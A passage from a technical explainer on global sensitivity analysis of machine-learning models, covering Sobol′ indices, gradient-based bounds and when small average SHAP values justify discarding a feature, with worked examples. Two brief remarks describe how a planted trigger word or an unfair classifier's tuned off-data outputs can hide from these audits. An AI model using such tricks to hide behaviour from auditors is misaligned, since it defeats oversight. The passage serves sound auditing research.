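The first-order index ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$, and the total index reverses the order. Both rankings are correct, but they have different uses. Saltelli and colleagues use the first-order index for factor prioritization, so someone who could learn the value of only one input should choose $x_2$, but someone who had to do without one input would lose most by giving up $x_1$.

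Saltelli and colleagues use the total index for factor fixing, and so for any claim that a model ignores a feature. A total index of zero is necessary and sufficient to claim that a feature has no effect, while a first-order index of zero is necessary but not sufficient, as $x_3$ shows.

In *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis*, Schuler (2025) applied both indices to a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Passenger class, age, and the number of siblings or spouses aboard ranked highest, and Schuler retrained the model without the two lowest-ranked features, fare and the number of parents or children aboard. Sex also scored low, although it was one of the two strongest factors in both local explanations that Schuler shows. This is probably because the tool encodes sex as two columns, "female" and "male", and varies each column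 independently when estimating the indices. The model therefore receives passengers who are both female and male, or neither, and its response to them affects the indices.

### What variance leaves out

Squaring removes the sign, so neither index can show the direction of an input's effect. For example, the outputs $Y$ and $-Y$ have identical indices. The curve $f_i$ keeps the sign, so the natural remedy is to plot it. In the Ishigami function, $f_1$ rises in the middle of the range and falls near both ends, but the index of 0.31 doesn't show this. However, $f_i$ averages over the other inputs, so it can be flat when large effects in opposite directions cancel.

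Variance also gives little weight to rare events, even large ones. A word that appears in one input out of 10,000 and shifts the output by ten standard deviations accounts for about 1% of the variance, if it acts independently of everything else. An analyst who discards everything below 2% would discard this word, which might be a deliberately planted trigger. A claim that a model never does something can therefore be false even when the total indices are small.

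Partly for such reasons, researchers have developed *moment-independent* measures, which compare the whole distribution of the output with its distribution when one input is fixed. Razavi and colleagues list several, including the Borgonovo index, which uses the area between the two distributions, and PAWN, which uses the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Others use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the input narrows down the output. These measures detect an input that changes the shape of the distribution without changing its mean. But they too average over the values of the input, so the rare word would have a Borgonovo index of at most about 0.0002, which makes it look even less important. When the concern is whether the output crosses a threshold, Saltelli and colleagues suggest separating the runs that cross it from those that don't and checking which inputs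 differ between the two groups.

### Applying the indices to a neural network

To use any of this on a network, the analyst needs an output that is a single number and a probability distribution over inputs. For a classifier, the output can be the probability $p$ of a class or its logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$. This choice affects how much features appear to interact, so a claim about interaction should state the scale. Suppose two independent features are each present half the time, and each adds 3 to a logit that starts at −6. They don't interact on the logit scale, but on the probability scale their interaction accounts for a quarter of the variance, because the second feature raises the probability much more when the first is already present.

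The inputs can be the columns of a table, the tokens of a text (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads), or attributes of a prompt. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses attributes of a prompt. It measures language models' political positions from their answers, and attributes the variation to the prompt's language, its phrasing and the format of the answer options. It does this with an analysis of variance, which is the version of this decomposition for categories.

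In *Brittlebench* (2026), the output is whether a model answers a question correctly, coded as 1 or 0. The inputs are the question, the change made to the prompt, and the run, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The variance left after accounting for each question's average difficulty is the total index of prompt and run together, before it is divided by the total variance. The leftover variance includes differences between runs, so *Brittlebench* treats its figure for prompts as an upper bound.

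Some decompositions into interactions divide the output score itself rather than its variance. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, used such a decomposition and measured how the parts changed when they altered the prompt slightly. Larger scale and supervised fine-tuning were among the factors associated with lower sensitivity across 50 open models, and the difference was mainly in interactions between few input variables. Each decomposition explains only one score, so a global result would require averaging over a distribution of prompts.

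The inputs can also be internal components. Sobol′ showed that the total index of an independent input equals

$$T_i = \frac{E\big[(f(x) - f(x'))^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $x'$ is the same as $x$ except for a fresh random value of $x_i$. Activation patching has nearly the same form. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, use the formula with activations from other, similar prompts as the fresh values, and with the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one as the output. They tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". Their method ranked a first-layer component first out of 24, whereas three standard importance scores had placed it between ninth and thirteenth.

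They also replaced the same activation with zeros and found that swapping scored 2.31 times as high as zeroing. For an independent input, the ratio could not exceed 2, because zeroing fixes the input at one value and the squared error from doing that can't be less than the total index. Sampling error might explain the excess. Dependence is another likely cause, since the network computes all its activations from the same prompt and a swap can create combinations that no prompt produces. Guo and colleagues derive an error bound that allows for dependence, so their scores are better read as approximations to total indices.

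In the case of images, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, studied a classifier that looks for defects in photographs of welds. They took one photograph, varied its brightness, rotation and tilt together in 1,000 random combinations, and recorded the logit of the predicted probability. They then fitted an *emulator*, a cheap statistical model that stands in for the expensive one, and computed the indices from it. Tilt had a first-order index of 0.37, brightness 0.17 and rotation 0.11, so interactions produced the remaining 35% of the variance. Adding up the shares that involve each input gives total indices of about 0.69, 0.42 and 0.30. (The paper's text puts brightness and rotation at 0.03 each, but in its table that is the share of the interaction between them.)

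The same team tested a classifier that checks brand emblems in BMW's factories, using 100 photographs taken under different lighting and at different angles. The interaction between brightness and rotation had the largest share, at 0.40, followed by rotation alone at 0.37 and brightness alone at 0.23. A test that varied only brightness or only rotation would have missed the interaction. The emulator fitted this classifier less well, with a relative error of 0.23 compared with 0.057 for the welds, so the order of the two largest shares is uncertain.

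The weld analysis is global with respect to brightness, rotation and tilt but local to a single photograph. Bahr and colleagues do not determine whether the indices hold across the dataset. Supporting a claim about welds in general would require varying the photograph as well.

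## When do averaged gradients describe the whole input distribution?

A gradient describes a model only near a single input, but an analyst can average gradients over many inputs drawn from the distribution that the claim covers. This usually takes much less computation than estimating total indices. There are several ways to average, and they support different claims.

### Elementary effects

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a cheap method for models with many inputs. The analyst rescales every input to run from 0 to 1, divides that range into a few levels, picks a random starting point on the resulting grid, and moves one input by a fixed step $\Delta$. The *elementary effect* of input $i$ at that point is

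$$EE_i(x) = \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_d) - f(x)}{\Delta}.$$

The analyst then changes the next input from the new point, and continues until each input has changed once. This path takes $d + 1$ runs and gives one elementary effect per input. The analyst repeats the procedure from other random starting points. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) applies the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body. With seven inputs, each path takes eight runs, so the 20 paths for each case take 160 simulations.

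Each step still changes only one input, but the values of the other inputs differ from path to path. If an input's elementary effects vary a lot, the input acts nonlinearly or interacts with others. Morris therefore reported the standard deviation of these effects along with their mean.

The trouble with the mean is that positive and negative effects cancel. For a uniform input between 0 and 1, and a step small enough to give the derivative,

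$$E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right] = E\big[f(1, x_{\sim i}) - f(0, x_{\sim i})\big],$$

because adding up a slope along a line gives the difference between its ends. So the signed mean gradient is the end-to-end comparison from one-at-a-time analysis, averaged over the other inputs. It can support a claim about the average direction of an effect. But it is zero for any input whose effect rises and then falls back to where it started.

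In 2007 Francesca Campolongo, Jessica Cariboni and Andrea Saltelli replaced the signed mean with the mean of the absolute effects, which cannot cancel. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) suggests comparing the two, because a large absolute mean with a small signed mean is a sign that positive and negative effects cancelled.

The absolute mean often ranks inputs much as the total index does, though its inventors did not prove a connection. A small change to the method gives the total index itself. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) recommends moving each input in turn from the same random starting point, and notes that such a sample can be used to compute both measures. For the total index, the moved input must take a new random value, as in Sobol′'s formula.

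### From squared gradients to the total index

The *mean squared gradient* of an input is

$$\nu_i = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right],$$

with the average taken over the whole input distribution. The literature calls it a derivative-based global sensitivity measure. Sobol′ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, proved that it limits how large the total index can be.

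Their proof starts with the part of the output that depends on $x_i$, either alone or through interactions:

$$u_i(x) = f(x) - E[Y \mid x_{\sim i}].$$

The variance of $u_i$ is $T_i\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, by the definition of the total index. $u_i$ and $f$ have the same derivative with respect to $x_i$, because the part subtracted from $f$ doesn't contain $x_i$. The average of $u_i$ over $x_i$, with the other inputs fixed, is zero.

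The last fact allows us to use the one-dimensional *Poincaré inequality*. If a smooth function $g$ averages to zero over an interval of length $L$, then

$$E[g^2] \le \left(\frac{L}{\pi}\right)^2 E\big[(g')^2\big]$$

for a uniform input. The idea is that such a function must cross zero somewhere, so it can only be large elsewhere if it has enough slope to get there. Applying the inequality to $u_i$ along every line on which only $x_i$ changes, and then averaging over the other inputs, gives

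$$T_i \le \left(\frac{L_i}{\pi}\right)^2 \frac{\nu_i}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

For a Gaussian input, the constant $(L_i/\pi)^2$ is replaced by the input's variance, $\sigma_i^2$. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) shows that the constant is never smaller than the input's variance. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) lists constants for several other distributions, including the exponential, whose constant is four times its variance.

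The bound can be close to the total index. If the output is linear in an input, the bound is exact when that input is Gaussian and 22% too high when it is uniform. Sobol′ and Kucherenko tried the bound on a test function with fifteen Gaussian inputs, and it never exceeded the total index by more than 26%.

If a feature's bound is 0.01, its total index can be no higher, so the analyst can claim from gradients alone that the feature has no effect, within that tolerance. To discard several features together, the analyst can add up their bounds, as with total indices. Discarding a thousand features while losing at most 1% of the variance therefore requires bounds that average no more than 0.00001.

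For Gaussian inputs there is also a lower bound, which Kucherenko (2026), in *The history of Derivative based Global Sensitivity Analysis*, gives in a set of lecture slides:

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 \left(E\left[\partial f/\partial x_i\right]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \;\le\; T_i \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_i^2\, E\left[(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The difference between the two bounds is proportional to the variance of the gradient. If the gradient is nearly the same at every input, the bounds almost meet, so the analyst knows the total index. If it varies a lot, the lower bound may be close to zero and the upper bound far above 1.

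### What the bound assumes

The inputs must be independent. Otherwise, fixing the other inputs changes the distribution of $x_i$, and the constant for its overall distribution no longer applies along each line where only $x_i$ varies.

The function must also be smooth enough that adding up its derivative recovers its changes. It can have kinks, so the bound covers networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. But the bound fails for functions with jumps, such as a classifier's final label. The label is constant except at the boundaries between classes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere even though the label depends on the input. The analyst has to use the probability or the logit instead.

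The input distribution must not have gaps. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input that is uniform on two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A smooth function can equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, rising only in the gap between them, where there are no inputs. Its mean squared gradient is zero even though the input completely determines the output, so no constant can make the inequality hold.

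The bound can also change when an input is re-expressed on a nonlinear scale. Multiplying an input by a fixed factor, such as converting metres to feet, leaves the bound unchanged because the changes in the constant and the mean squared gradient cancel. Roustant and colleagues consider $Y = x_1 + x_2$ with two standard Gaussian inputs, where each total index and each bound is ½. If we express the same inputs as percentiles, the total indices stay at ½ but the mean squared gradients become infinite, because near the 0th and 100th percentiles a tiny change in percentile is a huge change in the underlying value. Normalising features by rank could therefore make the bound infinite and so uninformative.

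### The Ishigami function

The Ishigami function, whose total indices we know exactly, shows how badly the bound can do even when all these assumptions hold. Each input has a range of length $2\pi$, so the constant is 4, and the output variance is about 13.84. The mean squared gradients follow from the formulas for the gradient:

$$\nu_1 = \tfrac12 E\big[(1 + 0.1x_3^4)^2\big] \approx 7.7, \qquad \nu_2 = 49\,E\big[\sin^2 2x_2\big] = 24.5, \qquad \nu_3 = 0.08\,E\big[x_3^6\big] \approx 11.0.$$

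| Input | Signed mean gradient | Mean squared gradient | Upper bound on total index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 24.5 | 7.1 | 0.44 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 0.24 |

All three signed means are zero because the output is the same at both ends of every input's range. An analyst who averaged raw gradients would conclude that none of the inputs affects the output.

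The upper bounds are correct but useless, since a total index can't exceed 1 anyway. They also put the most important input last. The total indices rank the inputs $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, while the mean squared gradients rank them $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_1$. Taking absolute values instead of squares gives the same wrong order, with means of about 1.9 for $x_1$, 4.5 for $x_2$ and 2.0 for $x_3$.

The reason is that a faster oscillation has steeper slopes but doesn't move the output any further. The Poincaré inequality for a uniform input is exact for half a cosine wave, which runs from one peak to the next trough. With $k$ half-waves in the same range, the variance is the same but the mean squared gradient is $k^2$ times as large. The effect of $x_1$ has the shape of a sine wave with two half-waves, so its bound is four times too high, and the effect of $x_2$ has four half-waves, so its bound is sixteen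 times too high. The bound for $x_3$ is thirteen times too high because $x_3^4$ is almost flat in the middle of the range and very steep near the ends.

Sudret and Mai (2014), in *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions*, give a formula that makes this precise for Gaussian inputs. They write the model as a sum of uncorrelated polynomials. The total index of $x_i$ adds up the variance shares of all the polynomials that contain $x_i$. The gradient bound adds up the same shares, but multiplies each by the degree of $x_i$ in that polynomial. A cubic term therefore counts three times as much as a linear term with the same variance. Dividing the bound by the total index gives the average degree of the input's effect, so bounds are fairly comparable only between inputs with similar average degrees.

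Misranking doesn't require a function as wavy as Ishigami's. Sobol′ and Kucherenko constructed this one, with four uniform inputs between 0 and 1:

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(x_i - \tfrac12\right) + 50\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right)^5.$$

The first two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each have a total index of 0.289, and the other two each have 0.237. But the mean squared gradients are 1.22, 3.26, 1 and 1, which makes $x_2$ look more important than the other three inputs together. The steep fifth power inflates the mean squared gradient for $x_2$, even though the interaction contributes equally to the total indices of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

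Ranking inputs by mean squared gradient sometimes gives the right order. On another standard test function, a product of factors with the same V-shaped form, the bound is about 4.9 times the total index for every input, so the inputs stay in the correct order. But an analyst would already have to know a good deal about the model to know that all inputs act with the same shape. An analyst can therefore discard inputs with a small mean squared gradient, but can't use large values to rank the others.

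Larger steps can do better than derivatives here because they measure how far the output moves. A Morris design with four levels and steps of two-thirds of the range gives mean absolute effects of about 7.7, 7.9 and 6.2 for the Ishigami inputs, which still puts $x_2$ slightly ahead of $x_1$ but now puts $x_3$ last. But the coarse grid also introduces errors. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that Morris's method can't detect variation on a scale much finer than the step. On this grid, every step in $x_1$ happens to raise the output, so its signed mean is also 7.7 and the wave looks like a steady upward trend.

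### Tighter bounds

Some of the slack comes from counting all slopes equally. A steep slope near the end of an input's range affects only the few values beyond it, but one in the middle separates half of the values from the other half. For a uniform input between $a$ and $b$, one can therefore weight each squared gradient by its position:

$$T_i \le \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\, E\left[\frac{(x_i - a)(b - x_i)}{2}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

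This version, which Kucherenko and Iooss include in their survey, is exact for a straight line. For the Ishigami function, it gives bounds of about 1.7 for $x_1$, 5.9 for $x_2$ and 0.87 for $x_3$. The improvement is large for $x_3$, whose steep slopes are near the ends of its range, but the bounds for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are still above 1.

Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, choose the weight to suit the model. They estimate the curve of the input's average effect and derive the weight that makes the inequality exact for that curve. The bound then equals the total index if the other inputs change only the size of this input's effect, not its shape. The method requires a curve that always rises or always falls, and none of the three Ishigami curves does. Heredia and colleagues say it may still give useful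 numbers when such a curve fits the real one closely.

Dependent inputs are harder to handle. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (Heredia, 2026) allows inputs to depend on one another within a block, as long as the blocks are independent. Heredia tested the result on a river flooding model with eight inputs, where one block, for example, contains the river's flow rate and the roughness of its bed. With 80 gradient evaluations per estimate, the weighted bounds were tighter than unweighted ones for every block and both outputs. Most were very accurate, but the bound for the effect of the dyke's height on its maintenance cost was less so.

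A bound of this kind applies to a whole block and gives no information about the individual inputs inside it. In ordinary text, every word depends to some extent on the others, so the only safe block is the entire text, whose total index is 1 by definition.

Yang (2025), in *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link*, uses derivatives to bound an index that measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. Entropy takes account of the whole distribution of the output, and Yang intends the method for skewed and heavy-tailed distributions.

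### Gradients of a neural network

One advantage of applying these methods to neural networks is that the derivatives take little computation. Estimating them by nudging each of the $d$ inputs separately takes $d + 1$ runs of the model at every sampled point. A *backward pass*, the procedure that computes gradients during training, works back from the output to get the derivatives for all the inputs at once. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, this takes at most four to six times as much computation as running the model, however many inputs it has. A thousand sampled images need a thousand backward passes, whether each image has a hundred pixels or a million.

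The same gradients can also be used to find important combinations of inputs. Kucherenko describes *active subspaces*, which come from averaging the product of every pair of derivatives, $E[(\partial f/\partial x_i)(\partial f/\partial x_j)]$, and arranging the averages in a matrix. The mean squared gradients lie on its diagonal, and its main eigenvectors are the combinations of inputs along which the output changes most. In one example with 100 inputs, ten matter individually, but the output depends on only one combination because it is the square of a weighted sum. This method could suit neural networks, whose relevant features are often combinations of pixels or activations.

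The first obstacle in a network is *saturation*, in which the output has already changed as far as it can and the gradient vanishes. If a classifier turns a score $z$ into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1 - p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. When a film review is full of praise and the classifier gives it a probability close to 1 of being positive, every word may have a gradient close to zero, even though the praise produced that high probability.

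Saturation doesn't contradict the Poincaré bound, because the gradient must be large somewhere in the input range, but the sample may not include that place. Suppose a feature $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the output is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-1000x})$, which is practically a switch from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$. The feature determines the output completely, so its total index is 1. The true bound is about 135, which is valid but useless. Nearly all the slope lies between −0.01 and 0.01, where only 1% of inputs fall. A random sample of 50 inputs misses that strip about 60% of the time, and the estimated bound is then below 0.004, so an analyst who relied on it would wrongly discard the feature.

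This problem also occurs, less severely, with milder functions. In a test with four inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss found that estimated bounds could fall below the true total indices when the sample had fewer than 30 points. Using the logit as the output removes the saturation caused by the final conversion to a probability, but units deeper in the network can still saturate, and inactive ReLUs still pass back no gradient.

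Language models present a more basic obstacle because tokens are discrete. The gradient is taken in embedding space, where GPT-2 small, for instance, has 50,257 token embeddings in 768 dimensions. A small step away from the embedding of "good" leads to a point that matches no token and that text input never produces. A large gradient may therefore describe a change that no edit to the text can make.

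A small gradient doesn't guarantee that a network's output varies little across real tokens either. The output could be almost flat around every token's embedding and still differ greatly from one token to another, because the distribution of real tokens consists entirely of isolated points, the extreme case of the gaps that Roustant and colleagues describe. Adding continuous random noise to the embeddings could restore the bound, but the resulting claim would be about the network's behaviour on noisy embeddings rather than on text.

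The analyst can avoid the problem by replacing a token with a random one, as in Sobol′'s formula, instead of taking derivatives. This estimates the total index directly and uses only inputs that the model could receive. But it requires a separate run for every token replaced, so it loses the main advantage of the backward pass, which covers all tokens at once. And if the analyst draws the replacement without regard to the rest of the sentence, many of the resulting sentences will be unnatural.

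## When does a small average SHAP value mean that a feature can be ignored?

SHAP values compare the model's outputs at inputs that may be far apart and need no derivatives, so saturation and jumps cause much less trouble than they do for gradients. They also pick up interactions, because they measure what a feature adds to every possible set of other features. Many people therefore average a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and ignore the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, proved that this can fail completely, and that shuffling the data first makes it safe in one specific sense.

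### The formula

The SHAP value of feature $i$ at input $x$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - v_S(x)\big),$$

where the sum runs over all sets $S$ of other features. The *value function* $v_S$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the rest take their values from a random input $X$:

$$v_S(x) = E_{X \sim P}\big[f(x_S, X_{\sim S})\big].$$

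This is the *interventional* value function, as opposed to one that averages only over inputs sharing the features in $S$ with $x$.

The weights in the formula correspond to a random ordering of the features. All features start at random values, then switch one by one, in random order, to their values in $x$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when that feature switches.

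*Mean absolute SHAP* is the average size of these values over the input distribution:

$$\bar\phi_i = E_{x \sim P}\,|\phi_i(x)|.$$

Some people average the squared SHAP values instead of the absolute values. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) describe these averages as the two most common global summaries and say theirs is the first method for computing confidence intervals for either. The absolute value was harder to handle because it has a kink at zero, and the features people want to discard have SHAP values near zero. The intervals describe how features relate to the outcome in the data, so they don't directly cover claims about one trained model.

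Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten scientific papers that use mean absolute SHAP, on subjects from drinking water to dementia. Most focus on the highest-ranked features, and the scientists are careful about discarding features outright. But one study of wastewater treatment used the ranking to choose 4 of 32 features for closer analysis. That choice assumes that the other 28 are less worth a closer look, which is a weaker form of the inference that a feature with a small average SHAP value can be ignored.

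### Zero on every real input

In the main counterexample of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a model has two features, and all the real inputs lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, so its mean absolute SHAP value is also zero. Yet the model's output changes when the first feature changes and the second stays the same.

The value function makes this possible because it combines feature values from different inputs. Combining the first coordinate of one point on the ring with the second coordinate of another often gives a point off the ring, in the hole or in a corner. No real input lies there, but the model still returns an output, which is used to compute the SHAP values of the real inputs. With suitable outputs off the ring, the effects of the first feature cancel.

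The example below uses numbers simple enough to check by hand and is similar to ones that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found on small grids. Only the four combinations in bold occur in the data, each a quarter of the time.

| | Feature 1 low | Feature 1 middle | Feature 1 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature 2 high** | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| **Feature 2 middle** | **−1** | 0 | **1** |
| **Feature 2 low** | 3 | **0** | −3 |

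On real inputs, the output is −1, 0 or 1 depending only on whether feature 1 is low, middle or high. The average output is 0.

In one of the four real inputs, feature 1 is high and feature 2 is in the middle. If feature 1 switches first, feature 2 still has a random value, which is "middle" half the time and "high" or "low" otherwise. The switch therefore lowers the average output from 0 to ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1. If feature 2 switches first, the average output stays at 0, and switching feature 1 then raises it to 1. The two changes average to zero, so the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero. The same calculation gives zero for the other three real inputs.

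SHAP values must add up to the output minus its average, so feature 2 is assigned that whole difference. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5, even though the average output on real data is zero for every value of feature 2. Keeping feature 2 and discarding feature 1 would therefore be the wrong choice.

The four corner cells, which never occur in the data, cause this. If the outputs there were 1 on the right and −1 on the left, in line with the real data, the SHAP values of feature 1 that are now zero would be 1 and −1.

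These examples prove that the inference is invalid, but they don't show how often it fails in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found theirs with a linear program, which works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. The program searches for outputs that keep the SHAP values at zero on the real inputs while making the feature's effect as large as possible. A trained network is unlikely to produce exact cancellation on every input by accident. Partial cancellation is more plausible, since training does little to constrain the output for combinations of feature values that never occur. Someone could also arrange the cancellation deliberately, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work that disguised an unfair classifier by exploiting outputs on inputs unlike the real data.

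*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a constructed example of SHAP failing on a function that is not step-shaped, a regression model with two continuous features. It also cites an argument that SHAP scores can mislead even when the model is arbitrarily smooth.

### Averaging over every combination

If a model's outputs on inputs outside the data can hide a feature's effect, the natural remedy is to explain those inputs as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the *extended support* as every combination of values that the features take individually, which in the grid means all nine cells. Their Theorem 6 establishes that a feature has no effect anywhere on the extended support if and only if its SHAP value is zero everywhere on it. Feature 1 has SHAP values of 2 and −2 in the corners of the grid, so it has an effect somewhere on the grid. When the team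 constrained the SHAP values to be zero on the whole grid, their linear program found no counterexample, as the theorem implies.

Estimated SHAP values are almost never exactly zero, so Theorem 11 deals with small ones. It uses the *product distribution* $P^*$, in which each feature keeps its own spread but varies independently of the others. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the mean absolute SHAP of feature $i$ over the product distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Then some function $g$ that doesn't use feature $i$ satisfies

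$$E_{x \sim P^*}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big] < d^2 \varepsilon.$$

The analyst has to sample from the product distribution both when filling in the missing features and when choosing the inputs over which to average the SHAP values.

The analyst can sample from this distribution by shuffling each column of the data table separately, where each row is an input and each column is a feature. This keeps each feature's distribution but removes the dependence between features. The analyst then runs the usual SHAP software on the shuffled table and averages the absolute values. In the grid example, about a quarter of the shuffled rows fall in the corners, and the mean absolute SHAP value of feature 1 rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as that of feature 2.

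Exact SHAP values are rarely affordable because the formula covers every set of features, about a thousand sets for 10 features and a billion for 30. The most popular approximation, KernelSHAP, samples some of the sets and fits a linear regression that predicts $v_S$ from the features that $S$ contains. The regression coefficients serve as the SHAP values. Theorem 12 gives a guarantee for KernelSHAP itself, whether or not it is close to the exact values. If its mean absolute value on the shuffled table is at most $\varepsilon$, the error bound becomes

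$$d^2\big(\varepsilon + \eta\big).$$

The term $\eta$ is the largest gap, over all features, between the mean absolute value from the sample and its limit with unlimited data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't give a rate at which $\eta$ shrinks, but cite earlier work that found fast convergence in practice. Convergence has to be fast because the bound multiplies $\eta$ by $d^2$ too. With 100 features, an $\eta$ of 0.000025 adds 0.25 to the bound, which is the largest possible variance for outputs between 0 and 1.

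### Where the factor $d^2$ comes from

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove their theorems with Lie algebras, a tool for studying operations whose order matters. The variance decomposition gives a shorter proof of the bound for the product distribution and explains the factor $d^2$. Only the first step of this derivation comes from a published source.

That step is an identity. When the inputs are independent,

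$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{f_u(x)}{|u|},$$

where $u$ runs over all sets of inputs that contain $i$, and $f_u$ is the term of the decomposition for that set. Each interaction is thus shared equally among its inputs. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, work this out for three features:

$$\phi_1 = f_1 + \tfrac12\,(f_{12} + f_{13}) + \tfrac13\, f_{123}.$$

*Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) gives a short proof that treats each term separately. In the random ordering, a term $f_u$ averages to zero as long as any of its inputs still has a random value. When the last of them switches to its actual value, all of $f_u$ is credited to that input. Each of the $|u|$ inputs is equally likely to be last, so each receives $f_u/|u|$ on average.

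The terms are uncorrelated, so squaring the identity and averaging gives

$$E[\phi_i^2] = \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{V_u}{|u|^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{d^2}\sum_{u \ni i} V_u = \frac{T_i\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{d^2}.$$

The inequality holds because no set has more than $d$ inputs. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, every SHAP value lies between −1 and 1, so its square is never larger than its absolute value. Therefore

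$$T_i\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) \;\le\; d^2 E[\phi_i^2] \;\le\; d^2 E|\phi_i| \;\le\; d^2\varepsilon.$$

Since the left side is the smallest mean squared error achievable without feature $i$, this is the bound of Theorem 11.

The factor $d^2$ covers the case where the feature acts only through an interaction of all $d$ inputs, so its SHAP value contains only $1/d$ of its effect. If no interaction involves more than $k$ inputs, the same steps give $k^2\varepsilon$.

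The Ishigami function has interactions between at most two inputs, so $k = 2$. The identity gives these values:

| Input | Mean absolute SHAP | Mean squared SHAP ÷ variance | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.88 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| $x_2$ | 2.23 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| $x_3$ | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Four times the mean squared SHAP equals the total index exactly for $x_3$, which acts only through its interaction with $x_1$. For $x_2$, which interacts with no other feature, the mean squared SHAP already equals the total index, so multiplying by four gives a useless bound of 1.8. Because SHAP assigns $x_1$ only half of its interaction with $x_3$, both SHAP averages rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, even though losing $x_1$ would affect the model's output more.

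### How small is small enough?

Outputs between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so always predicting the average output, without using any features, gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. We therefore learn nothing about the feature from a bound above 0.25.

With 10 features and a mean absolute SHAP of 0.001, the bound is 0.1. This is 40% of the largest possible variance, so it hardly justifies discarding the feature. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, their variance is 0.09, which the bound exceeds, so it rules nothing out. With 1,000 features, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.00000025 for the bound to rule anything out, and an ordinary sample of KernelSHAP values can't establish that $\varepsilon$ is that small.

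The dependence on $d$ isn't just an artefact of the proof. Suppose 1,000 independent features are each on with probability 0.5, and a model outputs 1 if an even number of them are on and 0 otherwise. Every SHAP value is 0.0005 or −0.0005, which looks negligible. But changing any one feature flips the output, and the other 999 features together predict the output no better than chance.

Few real models are likely to depend on an interaction among a thousand features. If only pairs interact, a mean absolute SHAP of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.004 however many features there are. The analyst rarely knows that higher interactions are absent, but can settle for knowing that they are small. If terms with up to $k$ inputs account for all but a share $\delta$ of the variance, the derivation above gives

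$$T_i\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) \le k^2\varepsilon + \delta\,\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

Herren and colleagues describe a search that adds terms of the decomposition, starting with the smallest sets, until they account for a chosen share of the variance. This would give both $k$ and $\delta$, although the number of terms to check grows quickly with $k$.

Averaging squares instead of absolute values also helps, and it requires no extra computation. Suppose again that there are 10 features and the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.001. If every SHAP value is 0.001 or −0.001, the mean square is 0.000001 and the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. If instead the feature has a SHAP value near 1 on one input in 2,000 and almost none elsewhere, the mean square is about 0.0005 and the bound is 0.05. The mean absolute value is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish a feature that barely matters from one that occasionally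 determines the output. The bound based on squares also doesn't require outputs between 0 and 1.

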